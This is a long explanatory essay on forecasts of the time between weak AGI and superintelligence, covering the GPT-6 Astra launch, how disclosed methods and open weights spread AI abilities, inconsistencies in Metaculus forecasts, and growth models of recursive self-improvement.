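Live Science reports a smaller complaint about the same score. OpenAI's draft announcement to journalists listed 98.6%, but the published version listed 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, saw this as a case of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test with small changes to get the best result. But the two figures are ARC Prize's results for maximum and high effort, and OpenAI's stated policy is to report the best score at any effort. Picking the best of six runs does inflate a model's score, but here by only 1.3 points. That policy doesn't explain why OpenAI changed Astra's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to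 2.0% and then back.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the Astra briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He was tentative in suggesting that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI, saying "I think it might be about this model." Axios reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Business Standard notes that the company made no such formal claim in its launch materials.

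Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* conceded that Huang's post sounded like marketing, but agreed with his claim and accused independent critics of moving the goalposts. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, preferred the term "proto-AGI". He read Brockman as making a historical claim that a new era had begun, as one did with the first smartphone, even though it lacked some features of modern ones.

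The benchmark results don't settle whether Astra was the first AGI. Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on automating whole workflows, from 18.1% to 41.4%. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages many tests, OpenAI lists Astra at 61.2 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than both, at 65.7, which would be strange if Astra were the first AGI.

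People were still arguing in November, after stronger models had come out. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He judged Claude Fable 5.2 only "almost" there because it was still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. In February he had counted Metaculus's weak benchmark as one Atari game away, so his own definition is clearly harder to meet.

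Brockman's remark would almost certainly not count as a "confident credible statement" under the Metaculus rule. As a developer of the system, he is in a position to know what it can do, but "might be" isn't confident. The rule also requires a statement that the system can satisfy the four tests, and he was talking about AGI in general and mentioned none of them. Huang was more confident, but NVIDIA didn't develop Astra, and he didn't mention the tests either.

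Other forecasting questions deal with this problem more directly. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether any national government would declare by the end of July 2026 that its country had achieved AGI, and excluded casual remarks such as "this could be AGI". Metaculus' question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI* resolved as "No". A similar question about 2026 would be much harder to resolve, because Brockman said he believed his company had developed AGI, but the company's announcement did not make that claim.

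A statement from OpenAI that Astra can pass the four tests would be enough to count, though ideally OpenAI would also publish the runs. If critics objected, the committee would decide.

### How late recognition changes the gap

Delays in recognising the weak benchmark make the measured gap shorter, even though nothing technical has changed. Suppose that events go as follows:

| Date | Event | Months until the stronger milestone |
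|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | A lab has a system that could pass all four weak tests | 36 |
| July 2027 | The lab describes the system in public, but nobody runs the tests | 30 |
| July 2028 | A newer system appears and passes them all in a clean run, which becomes the official date | 18 |
| January 2030 | A system reaches the stronger milestone | 0 |

The official gap is 18 months, half the time the technology took. Someone who looked only at the official dates might conclude that progress was twice as fast as it really was. If the committee ruled that the older system had also qualified, the date would move back to July 2027 and the gap would become 30 months.

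The stronger milestone can be recognised late too, which has the opposite effect. In general:

measured gap = true gap + delay at the end − delay at the start

In the example, the delay at the start is 18 months and the delay at the end is zero. If people took 12 months to recognise the stronger milestone, the measured gap would be 36 + 12 − 18 = 30 months.

Whether the measured gap is likely to be too small or too large therefore depends on which milestone ends it. Superintelligence would be hard to overlook once it was in use, so the delay at the end would probably be short and the measured gap too small. With the strong benchmark, the measured gap could easily be too large, because somebody has to connect the system to a capable robot and give it a model car to build. A lab whose AI was already doing most of its research might not do that for years.

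For a government, the delay at the start matters most. If it waited for the official date in this example, it would have 18 months to act before the stronger system arrived, a year less than if it had acted on the lab's own description in July 2027.

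## How demonstrations and released code spread a new ability

A lab that announces a new ability helps its rivals even if it publishes nothing else, because they learn that the ability is possible. The lab can also publish its method, the code that trained the system, or the weights, which are the numbers the system learned in training. Each saves a follower something different:

| What the lab discloses | What a follower saves |
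|---|---|
| Proof that the ability is possible | The risk of spending heavily on something that can't work |
| The method | Experiments to find out what works |
| The training code | Weeks or months of engineering |
| The weights | The whole cost of training |

The most detailed estimates of these savings come from the history of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's late-2022 study for Rethink Priorities, traces how others caught up. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model, but had not realised how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve as they get bigger. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most helped others catch up faster. He estimated that if OpenAI had not published, it would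 have taken about six months for anyone else to make the same discovery, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

The GPT-3 paper also listed settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step of training. Cottier estimated that knowing these settings saved a follower about 8% of the computing cost, or $440,000. OpenAI kept its training code private. Cottier guessed that the code would have saved two months for EleutherAI, a research collective whose members mostly worked part-time, but only two weeks for Meta.

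Downloading a model's weights saves more than anything else on the list. Meta spent about $6 million on computing to build its own version of GPT-3, including failed attempts, whereas someone who downloaded a model of similar size could run it for a day for about $240. These are one researcher's rough estimates. Leading models now cost far more to train, which makes weights even more valuable relative to the other items.

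### How long followers took

Each delay below is the time between a disclosure and a well-known system that roughly matched the original or built on it. The cases from before 2024 come from a time when far fewer companies were competing.

| Disclosed | Original | Follower | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Proof | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
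| Proof and an outline of the method | AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, June 2021 | 7 months |
| Method | GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher, December 2020 | 7 months |
| Method | GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months |
| Code for running the model | AlphaFold 2, July 2021 | OpenFold, June 2022 | 11 months |
| Weights | LLaMA, February 2023 | Alpaca, March 2023 | 17 days |

Releasing a model's weights spread its abilities fastest. Short of that, abilities were not copied faster when developers disclosed more. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and described its training only in general terms. The Chinese company DeepSeek still matched o1 in four months, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. DeepSeek then released the weights of its reasoning model, R1, as a free download, and its chatbot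 showed users the full reasoning.

Anthropic disclosed even less about Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Only selected defenders could use it, which made it hard for rivals to train on its answers. But less than five months later, GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, had strong abilities of the same kind, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

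In the older cases, the time needed to catch up depended heavily on the follower. DeepMind and Meta could both read the GPT-3 paper, but DeepMind had a better model in 7 months, while Meta took 23 months to match GPT-3. Meta did benefit from coming later, since its final training run cost about $1.7 million, against $12 million for OpenAI's, largely because chips had improved. A delay can also look longer from outside than it was. Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind held back the paper on its model, Gopher, by about nine months, partly to slow the spread of the technology.

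AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won a scientific contest in November 2020. DeepMind outlined the method there but published no full paper or code until July 2021. By June 2021, a team led by Minkyung Baek and David Baker at the University of Washington had used similar ideas to build RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. DeepMind's code could run the trained model but not train a new one, so an academic project called OpenFold had to write the training code. Most biologists didn't need to wait for OpenFold, because DeepMind had also released the trained model's weights.

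Followers who used LLaMA, a language model from Meta, skipped the expensive initial training. A Stanford group took the smallest version and trained it a little further, for under $600, to follow instructions. In the group's own small and lenient test, the result did about as well as one of OpenAI's commercial models.

These delays don't show how much the disclosure helped. DeepSeek may well have been working on reasoning models before it heard of o1, in which case it would have built one fairly soon anyway.

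### A Portal run that others can repeat

GPT-6 Astra's run through the puzzle game Portal in September 2026 is a small example of a demonstration that outsiders can check. CozyBlaze, an AI enthusiast, described the setup publicly, according to Tom's Hardware. The model controlled the game through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other software, and a modified version of SourcePauseTool, which froze the game while the model computed its next move. The run took about 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls. It would have cost $571 at list price, but CozyBlaze's $200 subscription covered it.

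Anyone with the game, a similar subscription and some programming skill could build a similar setup to test whether Astra finishes the game again, or connect other models to it. If people tried each new open-weight model in turn, the date when one first finished would directly show how long this ability took to spread. CozyBlaze warned against treating the run as a benchmark, and a single game would be a narrow benchmark.

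A description like this helps more people use an ability that already exists. It would hardly help a rival lab build a model as good as Astra, because most of what makes the run possible is in Astra's weights, which OpenAI has not released.

### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes this from open source, which also requires the training data and code. The strongest openly released models are open-weight but not open source. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that the software nonprofit Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none disclosed its data in the detail that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

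Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. He took an open-weight model's score, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it, and counted the days since. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days.

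Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, so measuring it just after a release makes open models look closer than they usually are. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the lag behind those models is longer than three months.

The choice of test can matter more than either of these. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models when it came out in July 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, treats the same release as the moment when open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was more than a year old. One possible reason for the difference is that Raschka's chart starts in May 2024, the same month as the date 71 days before Llama's release, so it may leave out older closed models that Llama had also matched.

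In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry reported in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier on an index of cyber abilities by Epoch AI, a research group. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months for slightly older models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

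Open models have lagged state-of-the-art closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index since January 2026, compared with three months in an analysis from October 2025 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). The average is more useful than the lag on a single day, which depends on who released a model most recently. Mozilla estimated a similar lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

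All of these estimates could be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions or very similar ones, and open-weight developers may have done this more. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, by Nathan Lambert, gives a range of 6 to 18 months for the whole history of open models. Three months is therefore probably near the bottom of the plausible range for general ability.

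The lag may also grow soon. The United States has tightened its rules on renting out advanced chips to Chinese companies, and closed labs are making it harder to train rival models on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the lag could reach nine months. How much the limits on distillation matter depends on how far Chinese labs rely on it. Lambert argued in Interconnects that distillation explained little of the success of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model.

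### Does release shorten the gap?

The main argument that releasing code speeds up progress is that more people can then work on the system. The nanoGPT speed records are the clearest measured case. In May 2024, Andrej Karpathy's public code could train the smallest version of GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model, in 45 minutes on eight NVIDIA chips. Keller Jordan turned this into a race to reach the same accuracy in less time on the same hardware. Everyone who set a record published their code, and the next person started from it. By mid-January 2025, the record was just under three minutes, a fifteenfold improvement in less than eight months.

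Some of that gain came from fitting the code to those particular chips. Many tricks that help a tiny model don't help a large one, but some do. One of the early records used Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights during training. Moonshot AI later used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, which is about 8,000 times as large as the model in the race.

Publicity may also speed up AI progress by giving labs a target. When Metaculus proposed a yearly event to test the most general AI systems, a commenter objected that "humans are good at making numbers go up" and that famous benchmarks would make AI improve faster. Metaculus called the concern valid. The concern seems minor for the weak benchmark, whose tests labs mostly ignore, but it is stronger for tests that labs advertise.

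All these arguments share a problem: the gap ends when the *first* system reaches the stronger milestone, and the leader will probably build that system. Suppose the leader takes 24 months to get from the weak benchmark to the stronger milestone, and open-weight developers are six months behind. If released code halves their lag, they reach the milestone after 27 months instead of 30, but the gap is still 24 months. It shrinks only if the leader gets faster. A leader that learned enough from other people's releases to work 10% faster would finish in about 22 months.

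Leading labs apparently learned little from the open copies of GPT-3. The copies came two years later, when Google and DeepMind had already built better models and leading labs had their own private code. Cottier was 90% confident that training code released this late would bring forward the leading labs' next models by no more than a month. Code for a brand new result could help them much more, but labs rarely release it. Lambert argued in Interconnects that closed models keep making new tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". A lab that relies on distillation also needs somebody else's better model to learn from.

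A shortage of computing power also limits what followers can do with a release. Rethink Priorities found that it was the main obstacle to copying GPT-3. It now keeps most people who download a model as large as Kimi K3 from running it, let alone training a better one. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the configuration that Mozilla lists for running it needs at least 64 AI chips.

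Leading labs have also become more secretive about their methods, as Cottier predicted in 2022 with 70% confidence. OpenAI published GPT-3's settings but not o1's method. Meta, known in AI for its open Llama models, has moved to a closed model called Muse Spark. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, the research firm RedMonk found that developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons.

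One exception came in November 2026, when OpenAI published internal measurements of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, despite being almost three years apart, and that GPT-6.2 was far better. Rivals can infer that the large gains of those three years came from later stages of training, and that pretraining has begun to produce gains again. They learn that this is possible but not how to do it, which was enough for DeepSeek in 2024. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing the measurements helps competitors but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

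Release probably shortens the time from weak to strong AI only slightly, since most of the benefit goes to followers. Close followers might push a leader to hurry, but nobody has measured how much. A leader would depend even less on outside help if its own unreleased AI did much of its research.

Release matters more for how many people have a weak AGI before superintelligence arrives. If that gap lasted 28 months, the median Metaculus forecast in 2026, and open-weight models stayed three to seven months behind the leading models, anyone with enough chips could run a weak AGI for 21 to 25 of those months. Rules that apply only to the few leading labs would not cover most of the people using it.

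## How long forecasters say the gap is

Metaculus forecasts give the length of the gap in two ways. The obvious one is to subtract the median date for the weak benchmark from the median date for the strong one. Metaculus also has a question that asks for a length directly. The user casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked how long the first superintelligent AI would take to follow weak AGI. The two methods disagree:

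| Forecasts from | Weak benchmark | Strong benchmark | Months apart | Direct answer, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An older forum post | 14 April 2026 | 26 January 2031 | 57 | 25.8 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 | 32.8 |
| Mid-2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 38 | 28.1 |

The forum post is *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, the October forecasts come from Anthony's question page, and the newest come from a Metaculus listing made between mid-May and late July 2026. All of them predate GPT-6 Astra and the other strong models of autumn 2026.

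The two methods differ in the wrong direction. Superintelligence is a later milestone than the strong benchmark, so it should take longer to reach, but in every row the crowd forecast a shorter time for it.

The gap used to be much larger. A commenter on the forum post *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* was confused that forecasters expected strong AGI eleven years after weak AGI, but superintelligence only about ten months after the first AGI. Someone replied that people had pointed out this inconsistency at least twice and it still hadn't gone away. By mid-2026, the gap between weak and strong AGI was down to ten months. Nearly all of the recent narrowing came from the strong AGI forecast, whose median moved 31 months earlier after October 2025, while the weak AGI median moved by only six weeks.

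### What the direct question asks

The direct question uses the weak benchmark's definition of weak AGI, as a commenter on Grilo's *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (2025) pointed out. Both methods therefore measure the gap from the same event.

The forecasting questions measure the gap to different endpoints. The older forum post read the question that asks directly about the gap as ending at strong AGI, but the text that Grilo quotes has a much harder definition. It requires a superintelligent AI that can do any task humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in that field. The examples include Nobel-level science, psychotherapy, preparing food and competing in top-level physical sports. The AI can do these tasks itself or design other systems to do them, such as one robot that plays football and another that performs brain surgery.

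This definition differs from the usual meaning of superintelligence because the AI only has to equal the best humans, but it must also match them at physical tasks. Such a system could build a model Ferrari, answer exam questions and solve interview-level programming problems, which are the abilities the strong benchmark tests. A difference in definitions therefore can't explain why forecasters give superintelligence the shorter time, at least if they read the text.

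In one case, superintelligence could come slightly before the strong benchmark is met, but hardly by years. *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a copy of Grilo's post on another forum, quotes a clause under which an AI counts as superintelligent if it could learn or invent any missing ability in under seven days. Such a system might qualify before anyone gave it a robot and a model kit.

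According to a commenter there, the ruling on superintelligence depends on "widespread media and historical consensus". Another commenter imagined an AI that becomes superintelligent in 2027 and does harder and harder work, but isn't recognized as superintelligent until 2030. Historians might then date superintelligence to 2027, but forecasters would have to wait until 2030 to find out. A dispute over the start date could also make the question impossible to resolve, because that date depends on the weak benchmark, which is loosely worded.

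### Medians do not subtract

A commenter on the older forum post suggested the most important explanation, which is that the median gap need not equal the difference between the median dates. This is true even for one perfectly consistent forecaster. Suppose she thinks that three scenarios are equally likely:

| Scenario | Weak benchmark | Strong benchmark | Superintelligence | Weak benchmark to superintelligence |
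|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2034 | 2035 | 8 years |
| B | 2029 | 2031 | 2032 | 3 years |
| C | 2033 | 2035 | 2036 | 3 years |
| Median | 2029 | 2034 | 2035 | 3 years |

Her median dates for the weak and strong benchmarks are five years apart, but if someone asks her directly how long superintelligence will take after weak AGI, her median answer is three years. Like Metaculus, she gives a shorter time for superintelligence than for the strong benchmark, although superintelligence comes a year after the strong benchmark in every scenario.

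The subtraction gives the wrong gap because the median date for the weak benchmark comes from scenario B and the median date for the strong one comes from scenario A. The strong benchmark does not follow the weak one by five years in any scenario.

The example is contrived, but the real forecasts could produce an effect of the same size. Suppose the length of the gap doesn't depend on when weak AGI arrives. If we fit smooth curves to the October 2025 quartiles for both questions and combine them, the median date for superintelligence is about 69 months after the median date for weak AGI, even though the median forecast for the gap was only 32.8 months. This happens because superintelligence comes late if *either* the wait for weak AGI or the gap is long, and the crowd thought that each could be very long.

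That is almost the same as the 68 months between the two benchmarks in October 2025, so this effect alone could explain the discrepancy if superintelligence came very soon after the strong benchmark. The same calculation for mid-2026 gives about 53 months. This would put the median date for superintelligence in early 2032, about 15 months after the median date for strong AGI, which is a sensible order.

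These results assume that the time until weak AGI and the length of the gap are unrelated. Somebody who thinks AI progress is slow in general will probably expect both to be long. If the two always went together in forecasters' minds, the effect would vanish and the subtraction would be right. But if weak AGI came late, more computing power and perhaps better robots could shorten the gap, which would make the effect even larger than in the calculation. The effect probably explains a large part of the discrepancy, but nobody can say exactly how much without knowing how individual forecasters connect the two.

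The direct answer is better in principle for somebody who wants to know how much time there will be after weak AGI, because it is a forecast of that time and the subtraction isn't a forecast of anything in particular.

### Other explanations

In mid-2026, 357 people had answered the direct question, while about 1,800 had forecast the date of the weak benchmark and 1,900 that of the strong one, so at most a fifth of those who forecast the weak date had also answered the direct question. If about half of the 357 expected a gap of less than 28 months, and everyone who skipped the question expected a longer one, only about 10% of all forecasters would expect less than 28 months. Differences in who answered each question could therefore explain all of the discrepancy in any of the three rows.

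The direction is plausible too, since people who seek out a question about superintelligence may be more inclined to expect it soon, though this is a guess about their motives. Metaculus could test it by comparing the answers of people who forecast on all three questions.

Out-of-date forecasts are a weaker explanation. Another commenter on the older forum post noted that people forget to update their forecasts, and the site's extra weight on recent forecasts only partly corrects for this. But in the October 2025 row, old forecasts probably made the subtracted gap shorter. *Forecasting AGI* reports that the median for strong AGI was around the middle of 2030 in early 2025, so by October it had moved about three years later. Old forecasts would have kept the October median earlier than current opinion, and correcting for them would have lengthened the gap.

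In mid-2026 the median forecast for strong AGI was quickly getting earlier. If it lagged three months behind what people believed, it was about a year too late, which would be enough to explain the ten-month difference in that row.

Finally, some forecasters may not be answering the question as written. Its title has "weak" in brackets, so readers can easily take it to be asking about the time from AGI to superintelligence. Whoever wrote the older forum post had looked at the question and still wasn't sure which definition of weak AGI it used. If the weak and strong benchmarks are 38 months apart, someone who counts from the strong one and answers 28 months expects superintelligence 66 months after weak AGI, which is consistent with the 38-month gap.

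Forecasters could make a similar mistake about robots. A forecaster might put strong AGI late only because of the model Ferrari requirement. If he then read "superintelligent AI" in the direct question's title and thought only of intellectual work, he would give it an earlier date. This would explain the October 2025 row if he expected the robot about three years after the superintelligence, or a little longer. Many people would find that gap believable, but he would be overlooking the direct question's requirement for top-level physical sports.

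One commenter suggested that the crowd was too small and too poorly motivated to remove "arbitrage opportunities". The point about motivation is fair, because nobody on Metaculus profits from finding two forecasts that conflict. There is therefore less reason to expect conflicts to disappear there than on a betting site.

### How the direct answers have changed

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has written many forecasting questions about AI, asked a related question in May 2020. Barnett, in *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, wanted the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent "oracle". In AI research, an oracle is a system that answers questions but does not act in the world. The answers to both questions have changed as follows, with quartiles in brackets where they are known:

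| Date | Months to superintelligent AI | Months to superintelligent oracle |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 48 | 20.8 |
| November 2024 | 42.2 (12.1 to 141.6) | 19.7 (4.5 to 119.1) |
| Early 2025 | — | 19.1 (5.0 to 97.8) |
| Mid-2025 | 29.9 (8.2 to 120) | — |
| Late October 2025 | 32.8 (9.5 to 135) | 22.4 (5.0 to 159) |
| Mid-2026 | 28.1 (8.5 to 117) | — |

The median for superintelligent AI fell by about 40% from the 48 months that Metaculus showed in September 2024. Nearly all of the fall came before mid-2025, and the median has been roughly flat since then, although AI improved a great deal over the following year. The fall may be due as much to a change in who was forecasting as to people changing their minds. The number of forecasters rose from 283 on casens' page in November 2024 to 320 in the mid-2025 copy from Metaculus, and the newcomers may have been more impressed by recent models.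 The median also hasn't declined steadily over the long term, since it was already 25.8 months in the older forum post.

The median for the oracle hardly moved from September 2024 to October 2025, staying between 19 and about 22 months. The question gained only nine forecasters between November 2024 and October 2025. With so few forecasters, a few people can shift the median. For example, it was 21.2 months with 239 forecasters, in a copy that Metaculus showed in autumn 2025, and 22.4 months with 240.

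The oracle has the shorter median, which makes sense because answering questions requires less than doing everything. An AI that equals the best humans at every task should also be excellent at answering questions, so the oracle should arrive first or at the same time. But the upper quartiles in October 2025 contradict that order. The crowd gave a 25% chance that the oracle would take more than 159 months, and a 25% chance that superintelligent AI would take more than 135.

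The explanation about medians doesn't work here. If one event always comes no later than another, a consistent forecaster's median and quartiles for it will be no later either. So either different people answered the two questions, or somebody was inconsistent, or forecasters thought that an oracle has to be far better than the best humans, while the other question requires only that the AI equal them. This shows that these small crowds produce inconsistent answers, and that a difference of a few months between two of their answers means little. It doesn't show that the same problem causes the puzzle about weak and strong AGI.

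### From eight months to ten years

In mid-2026, the crowd's forecast on the direct question gave a one-in-four chance that superintelligence would follow weak AGI within 8.45 months, and a one-in-four chance that it would take more than 117 months (almost ten years). In mid-2025, the crowd gave a 12.1% chance to a gap of more than 600 months (fifty years) and a 1.2% chance to a gap of less than a day.

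The median of 28 months is a poor summary of such a forecast because the range is so wide. The lower quartile is about a third of the median, and the upper quartile is about four times the median. By the crowd's estimate, a plan that takes 28 months has an even chance of being finished in time, and a plan must take less than nine months to have a 75% chance.

A community prediction can be wide because half the crowd confidently expects a gap of a few months and the other half confidently expects a decade, or because nearly everyone is unsure. In a divided crowd, some people may know something the others don't, so it would be worth finding out who is right. More discussion probably won't help much if everyone is equally unsure.

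The crowd has not become more certain about how quickly superintelligence will follow weak AGI. The upper quartile of its forecasts was about 12 times the lower one in November 2024 and about 14 times in mid-2026, so forecasters apparently learned little about the gap from nearly two more years of AI progress.

One sceptic in the discussion of the eleven-year gap found it unsurprising, because nobody has shown that crowds can forecast events so far ahead without past cases to learn from. Someone replied that some people who followed AI closely had anticipated its progress much better than most. That is a reasonable defence of AI forecasting in general, but anticipating the progress of language models is different from knowing how long a particular step will take.

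### Gaps that other forecasters have given

Few other forecasters have estimated the length of the same gap. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong tournament records, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. That forecast covered only one level of AGI, so it doesn't estimate the time between weak and strong AGI.

The scenario *AI 2027* has a much faster sequence than the Metaculus median, with a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence all arriving within months of one another in 2027. The gap is shorter partly because it starts at a superhuman coder, which is well beyond anything the weak benchmark requires.

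On Manifold, a market called *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* defined a fast take-off as superintelligence, along with major social, political or environmental disruption, within six months of the first AGI. Its 20 traders gave this a 20% chance of happening before 2030. The Metaculus forecast was similar, a 25% chance that the gap is under nine months, but it didn't also require AGI to arrive before 2030 or major disruption to follow. The Manifold traders may therefore have thought a very short gap more likely than the Metaculus crowd did, though a play-money market this small is not much evidence.

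The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* forecasts a different gap, from when an AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when AI actually does half of knowledge work. This gap is the time needed to release the system, adapt it to particular jobs and satisfy regulators. The post gives only a 25% chance that this will take less than three years. Three years is already longer than the Metaculus median for the whole step from weak AGI to superintelligence. Both forecasts could be right, in which case superintelligence might exist while people were still doing most of the office work that a much weaker AI could have done.

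## Arguments for a short gap and for a long one

The Metaculus crowd's quartiles for the gap run from about eight months to almost ten years. People at the two ends of that range disagree mostly about a feedback loop, now usually called recursive self-improvement. AI that is good at AI research helps its developers build better AI, which then helps even more with the next round. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and predicted an "intelligence explosion" after which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" (Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

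The weak benchmark doesn't test research ability, so the loop need not start when the gap does, and may well start earlier. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If AI is doing most of the research by the official date of weak AGI, progress will already be fast when the gap begins.

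### The growth equation and r

Economists describe research with an equation that also works for AI software:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is software efficiency, the amount of useful work a fixed set of chips can do. E is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data.

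The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, if that effort grows steadily.

While people do the research, better software doesn't produce more researchers. Once AI does all of it, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles as well. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises with every improvement if r is above 1, and it falls if r is below 1. The table assumes that λ is 1, that the lab never gets more chips and that the first doubling takes six months:

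| r | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Fifth | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 6 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 38 months |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 12 | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 96 | Over 500 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. If r is 2, the equation implies infinite progress soon after the twentieth month, which is impossible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that economists have checked such equations only against growth of a few percent a year, so nobody knows how well they describe growth many times faster.

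Progress might also slow down even if r is high. In *Efficiency vs Capability*, research capacity depends in the long run on whichever grows more slowly: the number of AI researchers the chips can run, or AI's ability to take over tasks that still need people. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so that r is 2, but each doubling of the technology increases that ability by only 0.4 of a doubling. The effective r is then 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and progress slows down.

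### Estimates of r

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), from the research group Forethought, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. That range covers almost every outcome in the table, from an explosion within two years to no explosion.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that existing estimates of r may be too high. They come from years when labs were rapidly adding chips, and some software improvements may have depended on those chips. If software efficiency doubled twice while research effort doubled once, the estimate of r would be 2. But if one of those doublings depended on the added chips, r for a fixed set of chips would be only 1. The estimates also measure how efficiently labs can train a model, while the number of AI systems that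 can work as researchers depends on how efficiently labs can run one.

Other researchers have estimated how strong the loop is today, while people still do much of the work. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, finds that the strength of a loop depends on the product of the strengths of its links. For example, if 10% better AI raised research output by 5%, and 5% more output made AI 2% better, one turn of the loop would return a fifth of the original improvement, and the process would die out. By Wu's rough calculation, the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but they are getting stronger.

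In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) calculated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which means that each turn now returns about 10% to 20% of the gain that went into it. He doubts that even complete automation would cause an explosion, though he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

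An r below 1 doesn't rule out a short gap, though. Suppose replacing human researchers with AI makes research five times faster on the first day, and r is 0.8. Progress then slows, but ten doublings take about 30 months instead of 12 years. The initial speedup can matter as much as r, so Davidson and Houlden treat it as a separate input, along with the distance to the physical limits of efficient software.

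### A sudden jump or a steep slope

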